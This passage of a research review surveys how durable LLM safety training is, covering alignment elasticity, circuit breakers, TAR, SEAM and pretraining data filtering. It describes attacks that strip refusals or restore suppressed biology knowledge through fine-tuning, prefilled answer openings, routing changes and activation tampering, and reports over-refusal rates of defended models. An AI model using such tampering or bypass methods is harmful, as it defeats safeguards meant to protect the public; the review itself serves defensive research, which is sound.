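*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) bases its explanation on data compression. A good compression program gives common things shorter codes than rare ones. A token with a probability of 1/2 takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/8 takes 3. Training a model to predict text is therefore equivalent to training it to compress text. A model of limited size that has to compress several datasets together does best overall by fitting the largest one well.

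Ji and colleagues consider a large pretraining dataset, a much smaller alignment dataset, and a third dataset, smaller still, that stands for later fine-tuning. As the third dataset grows, the model compresses both of the others less well. They prove that, under certain assumptions,

rate of loss on alignment data ≈ k × rate of loss on pretraining data

where k is the size of the pretraining dataset divided by the size of the alignment dataset, and the relation holds up to a constant factor. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, pretraining used about 130 times as many tokens as all of post-training, and far more than that relative to the safety examples alone. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to springs joined end to end. When someone pulls on them, the weaker spring stretches more.

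Their first experiment tested whether it is easier to move a model back than forward. They fine-tuned three Llama base models in stages, saved a version after each stage, and collected answers from every version. They then trained later versions on earlier versions' answers, and earlier versions on later versions' answers. Training loss was lower going back in every comparison, though the gap was sometimes tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721) and sometimes substantial (0.1589 against 0.2018). Ji and colleagues call this "resistance", but the lower loss might also mean that the earlier versions' answers were simply easier to predict.

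In the second experiment, Ji and colleagues trained Llama-2 7B and Gemma 2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers, then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. They did the same with positive and negative film reviews. The models with the most safe or positive training started with the best scores, but their scores fell fastest and ended up worse. The decline then levelled off, which Ji and colleagues take as a sign that the models had nearly returned to their pretrained behaviour. Scores also fell faster in larger Qwen models and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining.

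These results only partly fit the spring picture. Training on unsafe answers makes a model less safe whether or not anything is pulling it towards pretraining. And according to the theorem, ten times as much alignment data should make the alignment more stable, but the models trained on more of this data lost their alignment faster.

A better test uses harmless data and measures whether the model moves towards its base version. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two chat models on 3,000 of the 15,000 examples in Dolly, choosing those with the largest gradients, those closest to the median, or a random set. In the table, a lower KL divergence means the model ended up closer to its base version.

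| Examples used | Attack success, Qwen 2.5 7B | Attack success, Llama 3.1 8B | KL from base, Qwen | KL from base, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chat model) | 2.1% | 3.2% | – | – |
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| Random | 12.7% | 9.8% | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Median gradients | 5.8% | 4.9% | 0.18 | 0.68 |

The models that lost the most safety were also the closest to their base versions, as elasticity predicts. But the examples with the largest gradients were mostly tasks with short answers, which didn't match the chat models' wordy style. That mismatch may have caused the damage, as Qi and colleagues suggested for other harmless data, and short answers may just happen to be closer to what a base model would write. The researchers also checked whether the large gradients pointed back towards the base model's weights, and found modest correlations of 0.18 to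 0.41 in parts of the last layer and none in the middle layers. They call this evidence preliminary.

### Whether the explanations favour pretraining

If late training changes so little because of its objective, developers can fix the problem in post-training by making the model practise situations it would otherwise rarely meet. Recovery training supports this, since it made harmful openings much less effective. However, it did not protect the model from deliberate fine-tuning on harmful examples. A better objective can extend the effect of safety training further into an answer, but that effect may not survive if someone else trains the model with a different objective.

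Elasticity addresses that second problem. It is a theory about the volume of data, and it seems to favour pretraining because no other stage has room for so much. Its equations treat the model as if it had trained on all the datasets at once, so they do not include the order of training. Moving 100,000 safety examples from the end of training to the beginning would not change the prediction, while using 10,000 times as many might change it a lot. Anyone who cites elasticity as proof that the effects of early training last longer is adding an assumption about order.

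That assumption may be wrong, since models that Luo and colleagues trained on artificial grammars quickly lost a pretrained habit once new data contradicted it. Experiments on the timing of safety data can test the assumption more directly. Ji and colleagues do not argue for pretraining either. They say that cleaning pretraining data is effective but not cost-effective, and they hope for better alignment methods.

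### A commitment that resists everyone

Ji and colleagues use "resistance" for a model's tendency to keep its pretrained behaviour when its own developer tries to align it. If the elasticity theory is right, a safety commitment that is hard for an attacker to remove will also be hard for the developer to correct, because nothing in the weights distinguishes a developer's fine-tuning from an attacker's.

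Suppose a developer devoted 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data to a set of commitments. That would be about 59 billion tokens, more than the 45 billion in all of the 7-billion-parameter model's post-training. If the developer then found that the commitments made the model refuse nurses' questions about drug doses, the theory implies that this would be hard to change with ordinary post-training. The developer might have to repeat much of pretraining.

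Developers usually have more computing power and data than attackers, so a commitment could in principle be too expensive for most attackers to remove but still affordable for the developer to revise. That would not stop an attacker with a large budget or help the smaller organizations that adapt models for their own use.

The tradeoff between making safety training durable and keeping it correctable depends on who controls the weights. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can already stop outsiders from changing the weights freely, and it will often want to correct the model, so durability is less useful to it and more of a hindrance. With an open-weight model, the developer cannot correct copies that people have already downloaded. Durability is more useful there, but getting the commitments right before release also matters more, because a mistaken commitment would be just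 as hard to remove as a good one. The strongest candidates for early training are therefore narrow rules that developers do not expect to revise, such as refusing to help build biological weapons. Judgements about borderline requests are poorly suited to it because developers change them often.

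## Post-training methods that try to make safety deeper

If safety training is shallow because of the usual recipes, developers could fix it without changing pretraining. Recovery training is one attempt, and Hossain and colleagues count dozens of other defences proposed in the past several years. Several of these make it much harder to bypass a model's safety training with prompts. But most of the methods below failed against changes to the model's weights, and the one that held up best in independent tests left the model barely able to hold a conversation.

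### Circuit breakers and latent adversarial training

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, tried to make a model unable to carry on with harmful text, however an attacker got it to start. Their method needs a set of harmful answers and a set of ordinary conversations. They run the original model and a new copy on the same text, compare the activations, and train the copy to reduce two losses:

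loss on harmful text = max(0, cos(original activations, new activations))

loss on ordinary text = ‖original activations − new activations‖

The first loss reaches zero when the new activations are at right angles to the old ones. Later layers then no longer receive the information needed to continue the answer, so it breaks off or turns into nonsense. The second loss preserves the model's other behaviour. Only the first loss counts at the start of training, but the two have equal weight by the end.

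The table gives attack success rates for two chat models before and after this training.

| Test | Llama 3 8B, before | After | Mistral 7B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 12.4% | 1.2% | 57.8% | 4.9% |
| Optimized text in the request | 44.5% | 2.5% | 88.7% | 11.2% |
| Opening of a harmful answer supplied | 84.9% | 3.3% | 95.0% | 4.9% |
| Average of ten tests | 38.1% | 3.8% | 76.7% | 9.8% |

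The third row shows the weakness that gave shallow safety alignment its name, and a short round of late training almost removed it. The models lost less than 1% on standard tests of ability, but Llama refused 6.2% of harmless requests, up from 2.2%. Protection was also weaker for kinds of harm unlike those in the training data, and the researchers designed and tested the method only for single requests, not long conversations.

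They also tried leaving the model unchanged and training a probe to stop it when its activations looked harmful. On five of the tests, the better probe cut Llama's average attack success rate from 32.6% to 6.8%, while circuit breakers cut it to 3.1%. The attackers did not know about the probe, so the result may somewhat overstate its robustness. Circuit breakers, unlike a probe, are part of the model's weights, so it matters whether they still work after someone alters those weights.

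Latent adversarial training also works on activations. During training, an adversary program changes the model's activations to bring out harmful behaviour, and the model learns to behave safely anyway. Researchers hope that a model that can withstand these changes will also withstand prompts that nobody thought to train against. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites several groups that used the method to improve resistance to unfamiliar attacks, and ranks it with circuit breakers as the state of the art for making open-weight models resist hostile prompts.

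### How the training method changes refusal

Even the choice among ordinary training methods makes a large difference. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* compares three on base models with 8 or 9 billion parameters: supervised fine-tuning on 16,000 ordinary instructions and 4,000 safety examples, a version of this with written reasoning about why each request was safe or harmful, and a preference method called ORPO. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the attack success rate on 2,000 requests written to get past safeguards, and the second is the share of 250 harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that the model refused.

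| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 55.5% / 6.0% | 59.1% / 0.4% | 51.2% / 17.2% |
| Supervised | 47.8% / 59.6% | 44.2% / 36.0% | 35.3% / 62.4% |
| Supervised with reasoning | 45.3% / 42.8% | 38.6% / 0.8% | 36.6% / 24.0% |
| Preference | 21.8% / 34.4% | 3.4% / 31.6% | 18.8% / 32.0% |

Preference training did better than plain supervised training on both measures in all three models. Adding reasoning did little against these attacks but greatly reduced needless refusals, nearly eliminating them in Gemma. On a second set of 420 requests, reasoning also helped against attacks, lowering their success rate on Llama from 34.3% to 6.7%.

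The training methods also changed how the models compute refusal. In every model, supervised and preference training produced refusal directions that were more similar to each other than to the one produced by training with reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, the signal along the refusal direction peaked in the middle layers after supervised or preference training, but rose gradually through the whole network after training with reasoning. The training method is therefore part of the reason that refusal can depend on only a few components.

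The comparison is less controlled than *Beyond Shallow Alignment* suggests. The preference runs used 11,179 pairs of answers built from the safety data, and apparently none of the ordinary instructions, so some of their advantage may come from the difference in training data. The results are also somewhat unstable. When the researchers ran the same Gemma model twice, it refused 18 of 256 harmless requests the first time but complied with them the second.

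They conclude that none of the three methods provides everything a developer would want: refusal that is spread across the network, no loss of general ability, and behaviour that small, targeted edits can correct. The last is an odd goal for an open-weight model, because if the developer can change refusal with a small edit, so can anyone who downloads the model.

*Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) describes a clearer case of a training recipe taking a shortcut. A mixture-of-experts model has many subnetworks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The researchers suspected that ordinary safety fine-tuning teaches the router to steer hostile requests away from the experts that produce harmful answers, without repairing those experts. They tested this on the open model OLMoE by forcing the fine-tuned version to use the original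 model's routing while it read the request.

The original model gave harmless answers to three kinds of attack between 10% and 47% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 99% or 100%, but restoring the old routing lowered it to between 54% and 61%. A method that trained the unsafe experts directly scored 100% in normal use and 94% to 96% with the old routing. An ordinary test would have rated the two methods about equally safe. Because both are post-training methods, the shallowness in this model at least came from the fine-tuning method used rather than from post-training in general.

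### Putting the decision first

*ShallowDefend* takes the opposite approach to most of this work. It argues that if the first part of an answer largely determines the rest, the defender should use that part. It trains a model to write a short assessment of what the user is really after, then an explicit decision to comply or refuse, and then its reply. The training uses reinforcement learning on conversations in which an attacker spreads a harmful request over several innocent-looking messages.

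One version of the reward uses a simple rule to check the model's written decision against the correct one, since the researchers know in advance whether each training conversation is harmful. The rule also requires a reply, because otherwise the model could earn the full reward by deciding to refuse and then stopping. The other version uses a separate model to judge the reply, and lets the assistant steer the conversation somewhere safer instead of refusing.

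| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Rule reward | Judge reward | Qwen3 8B | Rule reward | Judge reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe replies, average of five test sets | 59.9% | 90.4% | 92.9% | 46.1% | 93.4% | 87.6% |
| Safe replies to attacks written by people | 38.0% | 58.5% | 71.1% | 22.3% | 75.2% | 63.1% |
| Harmless requests refused | 10.0% | 20.4% | 21.6% | 7.2% | 26.4% | 16.8% |

These are large gains, and scores on general tests of ability stayed within about a point of the originals. But the models refused at least twice as many harmless requests, and people still got harmful answers in a quarter to two-fifths of their attempts. The attacks were fixed scripts, so the tests do not cover attackers who adapt to the model's responses. Long conversations are hard for other defences too. X-Boundary, which separates harmful from harmless activations somewhat like circuit breakers, kept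 Llama safe in 97.9% of one set of automated attacks but only 52.0% of attacks written by people.

The researchers tested whether the decision controls the reply by overwriting it. An untrained model forced to begin with a decision to refuse gave a safe reply every time. When the trained models were forced to begin with a decision to comply, most replies were still much safer than an untrained model's, so training had changed more than the decision itself. The researchers then added harmful text after a decision to refuse. The trained Llama model became less safe gradually as that text grew longer, but the trained Qwen model soon did little better than the untrained one.

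*ShallowDefend* describes its defence as shallow by construction. It assumes an attacker who controls only the user's side of the conversation. Shallow safety can work well under that assumption, which a company that serves a model from its own computers can largely enforce. *ShallowDefend* therefore weakens the case for redesigning pretraining just to resist adversarial prompts.

### Training against tampering

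Two methods aim directly at altered weights. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced TAR, short for tampering attack resistance, which rehearses the attack during training. They start with a model that already has some safeguard. At each step they fine-tune a temporary copy as an attacker would, measure how unsafe the copy has become, and adjust the original so that the next attacked copy will be safer. In symbols, they look for weights θ that minimize

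λ₁ × E[ safety loss of attack(θ) ] + λ₂ × loss of ordinary ability(θ)

where the average runs over several simulated attacks. Calculating exactly how each change to θ would affect the attacked copy would be very expensive, so they treat the attack as a fixed shift in the weights.

The choice of safety loss mattered a great deal for suppressing hazardous knowledge. An earlier approach maximized the attacker's training loss, but the model learned to disrupt only the first few steps of the simulated attack. The attacker then recovered, so the protection was shallow in time. Tamirisa and colleagues instead trained the attacked copy to spread its predictions as evenly as possible over all tokens, and the resistance lasted for the whole simulated attack.

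"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" tests its method, TAR, on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for expertise relevant to weapons. On the biology questions, where guessing scores 25%, Llama 3 8B scored 70.5% with no defence. TAR lowered this to 28.1%, and the score averaged 35.2% after 26 kinds of fine-tuning attack. With four other methods, the model scored between 61% and 66% after the same attacks. TAR also lowered scores on general knowledge outside the restricted subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points.

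For refusal the gain was much smaller. The table compares three versions of the same Llama model after five fine-tuning attacks.

| Safety training | Conversation score before attack (out of 10) | Attack success rate after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 8.1 | 72.5% |
| Circuit breakers | 8.0 | 84.8% |
| TAR | 6.3 | 63.9% |

Circuit breakers had been very effective against prompts, but they did worse than ordinary refusal training against attacks that alter the model's weights. The method from Tamirisa and colleagues improved on ordinary training by less than 9 points, and it made the model noticeably worse at conversation. Robustness to prompts is evidently a poor predictor of robustness to altered weights.

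SEAM, a method from 2025, tries to make harmful fine-tuning backfire by damaging the model's general ability. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, explain that it adds a loss equal to

cos(gradient on harmful text, gradient on ordinary text)

Reducing this loss makes the two gradients point in opposite directions. If they are equally long and their cosine is −0.8, a small update that improves the model's predictions of harmful text by one unit worsens its predictions of ordinary text by about 0.8 units. An attacker therefore ends up with a model that complies with harmful requests but is less capable. SEAM also trains the model away from harmful answers and towards refusals. In Kuo and colleagues' copy of Llama 3.1 8B, it lowered the share of plain harmful requests that the model answered from 13% to 2% on one test set.

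SEAM's coupling between the gradients is a property of the weights as released, and it may weaken as further training changes them. Kuo and colleagues also found that both SEAM and TAR generally made models worse at following ordinary instructions.

Their 2026 tests also showed that both defences could fail against simple changes not covered in training. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to fine-tuning is therefore an incomplete definition of tamper resistance.

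### Independent tests of durability

A defence can also fail against the attack it was built for. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) retested TAR and a second defence, RepNoise, which trains a model's activations on harmful text to look like random noise. RepNoise's inventors had reported that their model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Qi and colleagues repeated the attack five times with the same model, data, code and settings, but with the training examples in random order, and the defence failed in some runs. Changing the random seed could defeat TAR too. Small changes to the software, the settings or the wording of the test also altered the results.

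Fine-tuning is noisy, so one failed attack is weak evidence that a safeguard is durable. In Cao and colleagues' experiments with harmless data, fine-tuning runs that differed only in their random seed produced models whose compliance with harmful requests differed by a median of 5 percentage points, and by as much as 26. An attacker can repeat a run and keep the best result, so a defence has to hold every time.

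Claims about TAR have become more modest. Qi and colleagues describe it as claiming to resist up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, while a revised version of the TAR paper, which cites their evaluation, claims hundreds. Qi and colleagues don't dismiss such defences, which may still make attacks harder, and compare them to safes, some of which are rated to withstand a skilled burglar with common tools for 15 minutes. A safeguard with a similar stated limit could be useful even if a determined attacker can get past it.

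Che and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. They used eight methods to suppress knowledge of dual-use biology in Llama 3 8B, then tried to recover it with five prompt-based attacks and six that altered weights or activations. The table shows scores on the WMDP biology questions for four of the methods. RMU, one of the methods, pushes the model's activations on hazardous text towards a random direction.

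| Method | Before attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | Conversation score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Circuit breakers | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 7.1 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

The best prompt attack against circuit breakers recovered 2 points, while the best tampering attack recovered 40. Tampering raised scores by about 31 points with or without latent adversarial training, so the training made no visible difference to durability. TAR resisted tampering, but the model struggled to write fluently. It still scored 54% on MMLU, compared with 64% for the original model, so multiple-choice scores badly understate how much TAR damaged the model.

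Models trained to refuse did no better than those trained to lose knowledge. Che and colleagues attacked eight such versions of Llama 3 8B, including ones with circuit breakers, latent adversarial training and TAR, and found all of them vulnerable to tampering. Hossain and colleagues later found the same for the five tamper-resistant models they tested.

The two kinds of robustness are partly related. Milder changes to a model, such as removing some of its weights or fine-tuning it on harmless text, tended to work best on the same models as prompt attacks. Deliberate fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models in the biology experiments, and on 60 of 65 when the UK AI Security Institute supplied prompt attacks that most of the team had not seen. Che and colleagues therefore suggest using tampering to stress-test closed models too, since it gives a cautious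 estimate of what a future prompt might achieve.

These results give mixed support to the argument for earlier safety training. Better post-training has made models much more resistant to adversarial prompts, and the remaining failures do not obviously call for earlier training. However, no method covered here has made safety withstand changes to the weights while keeping the model useful. These attempts span a few years and mostly used models with about 8 billion parameters, so they do not rule out a better method. None of the experiments tested refusals learned in pretraining against the same attacks.

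The results on knowledge give a more specific reason to look at pretraining. The fine-tuning attacks by Che and colleagues used at most 16 updates and 128 examples, yet they recovered more than 30 percentage points from every method that had left the model usable. For six of the eight methods, a single update recovered more than 25. So little training could hardly have taught the model that much biology, so most of the knowledge must already have been there. Qi and colleagues likewise found that unlearning methods often leave the targeted knowledge easy to recover. If a model had never learned the material, an attacker would have to teach it the material to get the same answers.

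## Pretraining without hazardous knowledge

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tested how well a language model resists tampering if it has never learned the hazardous material. They removed text related to biological weapons from the training data and trained models from scratch on the rest. EleutherAI, one of the organizations behind the work, explains the intuition in a blog post also titled *Deep Ignorance*, which is that a model that knows nothing dangerous is little help to an attacker even if it never refuses.

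### The filter and the models

The pretraining data contained about 410 million documents, too many to screen with a large language model at reasonable cost. O'Brien and colleagues therefore first searched every document for 6,178 scientific terms, which a language model had collected from papers on risky areas of biology. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went into the training data without further screening. A small classifier could then identify which of the remaining documents were actually about the unwanted subjects.

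In a test set, the keyword search caught 98% of the relevant documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. The classifier corrects many of these mistakes. On the midtraining data, it cleared nearly half of the flagged documents. Building both stages and running them on all the data added 0.83% to the computation needed for training.

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion of them in midtraining. One model trained on unfiltered data. For the "strong filter" model, the researchers discarded everything the keyword search flagged, which was 8.4% of pretraining documents and 9.4% of midtraining documents. The "weak filter" model had the same pretraining data as the strong one, but the classifier removed only 5.0% of its midtraining data. None of the models went through the usual post-training to become assistants,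 so they had no refusal training for an attacker to remove.

O'Brien and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with the WMDP biology questions, some of which are known to be answerable from the answer options alone. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. For 32% of the questions, three other language models all chose the correct answer without seeing the question. O'Brien and colleagues dropped those questions. They also used a second format, in which the model rates each possible answer separately and can't compare the options. Guessing scores 25% in this format too.

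| Training data | Multiple choice | Answers rated separately | General ability (average of four tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |

When the models rated each answer separately, filtering reduced their performance to roughly the level of guessing. On multiple-choice questions, it removed only about half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. Filtering hardly reduced general ability, although the strong filter lowered the MMLU exam score from 44.9% to 43.2%.

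The unfiltered model also had limited knowledge to remove. It scored 52.8% on the full set of biology questions, compared with 72.4% for Llama 3.1 8B, because the researchers stopped training it once it passed 50% and spent the rest of their budget on filtering experiments.

### How much tampering the models withstood

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on about 24,000 papers on the unwanted subjects. For comparison, they did the same to versions of the unfiltered model defended with circuit breakers, with and without latent adversarial training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this fine-tuning, more than ten times as much as the post-training defences withstood. Che and colleagues had needed at most 16 updates to bring back much of the knowledge that other methods had suppressed.

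The comparison left out TAR, which O'Brien and colleagues considered too resource-intensive and delicate. TAR had left the model barely able to converse in earlier tests, so filtering still has the best result so far among methods that keep the model useful, although it was not compared with every alternative.

The difference between filtering and circuit breaking was even clearer after harmless fine-tuning. Thousands of steps of training on Wikipedia articles left the filtered models' scores unchanged but quickly made circuit breaking ineffective. Articles on general subjects could hardly have taught the models much about biological threats, so the models with circuit breakers must have kept that knowledge all along. The filtered models' stable scores also mean that someone who adapts one for ordinary work is unlikely to bring back the hazardous knowledge by accident.

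Filtering did worse in one test, where the researchers altered the models' internal activations to draw out correct answers. Multiple-choice scores rose a surprising amount. The attack failed when the models rated answers separately, so the researchers suspect the attack taught the models tricks for multiple-choice tests.

The researchers also tried adding documents with false information about biological threats to the midtraining data. They found no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and the false documents often raised the models' scores on the biology questions. They suggest that even inaccurate text made the models more familiar with the subject, which helped the models exploit clues in the questions.

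### Whether 10,000 steps is enough

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning "is not a very large amount". Those steps used 300 million tokens, less than 0.06% of what each model saw in training. Someone who can run 100 steps already has the computers, code and skill to run thousands more at little extra cost.

They think good training data may be the harder thing to get. The WMDP questions and papers cost over $200,000 to produce, and they are a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous material. Nobody knows how much work a dangerous dataset would take, or how good it would have to be.

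Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that the computing for one of these fine-tuning runs costs about $50, and that someone who already had suitable data could undo the filter for less than $100 of computing. They treat 10,000 steps as roughly enough to recover the lost performance, whereas O'Brien and colleagues present it as an amount the models withstood. On either reading, filtering adds little to an attacker's computing costs. Most of the protection comes from the attacker's need to find the right text and know how to use it.

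### Information supplied in the prompt

A model pretrained without hazardous knowledge can still use that knowledge when it appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 difficult questions from the abstracts of papers on biological threats, then tested the models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. When given the abstract, the filtered models answered well, much as the unfiltered model did.

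Adding circuit breakers to a filtered model mostly stopped it from giving the correct answer when the prompt contained that answer. The combination also did better than either defence alone against prompts with worked examples and against attacks on the activations. But no defence in the experiment, including the combination, stopped an attacker who fine-tuned the model first and then supplied text containing the answer.

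This weakness becomes more serious as models get better at searching the web and reading what they find. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, O'Brien worries that companies are treating filtering as a robust solution. O'Brien writes that aggressive filtering "may work for a time" but will not hold up as models become more capable. A robust solution would have to stop a model from learning hazardous material later or reasoning about it when someone supplies it, and O'Brien thinks this needs new science rather than more of the known techniques.

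### Experiments at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic reported a similar experiment in 2025. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and pretrained models from scratch. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. The company describes this as a 33% reduction because it counts only the part above guessing:

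(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33

Tests of prose, code, general knowledge and harmless science showed no significant loss. The drop in hazardous knowledge is real but small, and the unfiltered model had little of it to begin with. Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning would restore that knowledge, so their experiment supports the claim that filtering can remove knowledge selectively but doesn't show whether the removal lasts.

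Their work on classifiers shows how hard it can be to choose a filter. Their most accurate classifier, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions, was too expensive to run on all the data, so they tried using it only to check documents that a smaller classifier had flagged. The resulting model scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than one trained without filtering. The filter may have failed because the researchers had measured accuracy on documents written by a language model, which were too different from real web pages.

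OpenAI filtered the training data for its open-weight model gpt-oss, cutting several biology datasets roughly in half and reusing its filters for weapons-related text, but the result was discouraging. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared the model with o4-mini, whose data had not been cut in the same way. After they trained away both models' refusals, the two performed about equally well on biology tests, as they did on general ones. Wallace and colleagues conclude that filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

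*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites this as a case where filtering was ineffective, but it is a weak test of removal. Halving a dataset still leaves many copies of any fact that appears often, and the two models may have differed in other ways that affected their biology scores. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, tried to remove nearly every relevant document. The OpenAI result better supports the narrower claim that partial filtering may achieve little in a large, capable model.

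### Larger models and other subjects

It is unclear whether filtering will work on the largest models. A larger model can learn more from each example, so the few documents that a filter misses might be enough to teach it the subject. The model might also work out dangerous facts from harmless ones. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists both as open questions. Experiments in 2026 found that filtering has a larger effect as models grow, but their results on how well the effect lasts were less consistent.

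Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical tokens inside them. An unfiltered model could predict medical text as well as the largest token-filtered model using about 1/7,000 of the training compute, and as well as the largest document-filtered model using about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering had a greater effect in larger models. For the same loss of medical knowledge, removing tokens did less damage to nearby subjects such as biology.

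The fine-tuning results were more modest. Rathi and Radford compared filtering with RMU, one of the post-training methods that Che and colleagues had tested. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing token removal took 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens as undoing RMU, but undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many. O'Brien and colleagues used document filtering, so the tenfold advantage they found may not carry over to other subjects and models.

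In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained data-filtered models with up to 5 billion parameters, mainly to compare them with a method that localizes knowledge in chosen parameters. As model size increased, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened on the removed subjects and stayed small on the others. The researchers suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can pick up from any text, while larger models learn more that is specific to a subject and so lose more when that subject is missing.

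Roland and colleagues also tested filters that miss a lot. When only half the training data had labels, filtered 800-million-parameter models did as well on the removed subjects as an unfiltered model would after 85% of its training. Filtering held up better against fine-tuning in larger models, but the fine-tuning used only about half a million tokens, roughly 1/600 of what O'Brien and colleagues used. Roland and colleagues expect a better-equipped attacker to recover some of the knowledge.

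The clearest negative result comes from protein models rather than language models. Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The filtered models were worse at predicting viral proteins, and this decline was greater in larger models, but they stayed about as good on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the removed data restored nearly all the lost performance, for less than $80 in computing even for the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models.

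Protein sequences are already public and well organized, so the attackers didn't have to gather and select documents from scratch. The result fits O'Brien and colleagues' view that much of the protection from filtering comes from the difficulty of getting the data. If so, how long that protection lasts depends partly on what anyone can download, which a model's developer doesn't control. Maiwald and colleagues therefore suggest controlling access to the most sensitive data or to the models.

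Developers may also be able to do more during pretraining than leave text out. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text and also trained the model at intervals to give such text a lower probability. To match an unfiltered model on medical text, their 1-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as many fine-tuning tokens as a model trained only with filtering. Stronger suppression made the model worse at predicting the text it was supposed to keep, but this tradeoff improved as models got larger. So far the result covers only medicine and fairly small models.

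### Missing knowledge and the case for commitments

*Deep Ignorance* is the strongest evidence for building safety in early. O'Brien and colleagues used the same architecture and amount of training for every model, then attacked the early and late defences in the same way.

However, the experiment varied the type of intervention as well as its timing. Filtering prevents a model from learning something, while circuit breaking tries to stop it from using what it has already learned. The result shows that teaching a model a missing subject takes more work than restoring its access to one it has already learned. It provides little evidence about whether a habit of refusing would last longer if a model learned it in pretraining.

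An attacker who wants to restore missing knowledge has to supply the facts through fine-tuning or the prompt. But undoing a model's commitment to refuse takes very little new information, no matter when in training the model learned it.

The filtered models answered questions about hazardous topics when abstracts supplied the missing facts, because filtering had not taught them to decline. A developer who wants a model to refuse such questions still has to train it to do so.

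Rathi and Radford found that filtering need not interfere with refusal training. They taught their largest models to refuse medical questions but answer ordinary ones. The model with medical tokens removed refused about twice as many medical questions as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary ones. It may simply have learned to recognize unfamiliar words. The model with whole documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The refusal training came after pretraining, and the researchers did not test how easily fine-tuning could remove it.

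Filtering also suits only some kinds of harm. Building a biological weapon takes specialized knowledge, but writing a threatening message or deceiving a user takes almost none. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering does not durably prevent tendencies such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests. To change those tendencies early, developers would also have to add or rewrite training text.

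## Pretraining on refusals, warnings and rewritten harmful text

Some researchers have tried to change what a model tends to do by adding text to its pretraining data or rewriting what was already there. In an early experiment from 2023, Tomasz Korbak and colleagues built human preferences into the pretraining of small models by scoring passages of training text and labelling them according to the scores. The model still learns from bad text, but it also learns which label goes with it, so a developer can later ask for text with the good label. Maini and colleagues report that models with about 100 million parameters wrote less toxic text after this kind of pretraining than after fine-tuning.

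In 2025 Maini and colleagues extended the idea to SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, using a method they call Safety Pretraining. They report that the method cut the attack success rate from 38.8% to 8.4%. Only about half of that improvement comes from the training data, and other groups that tampered with the same models got mixed results.

### How Safety Pretraining changes the data

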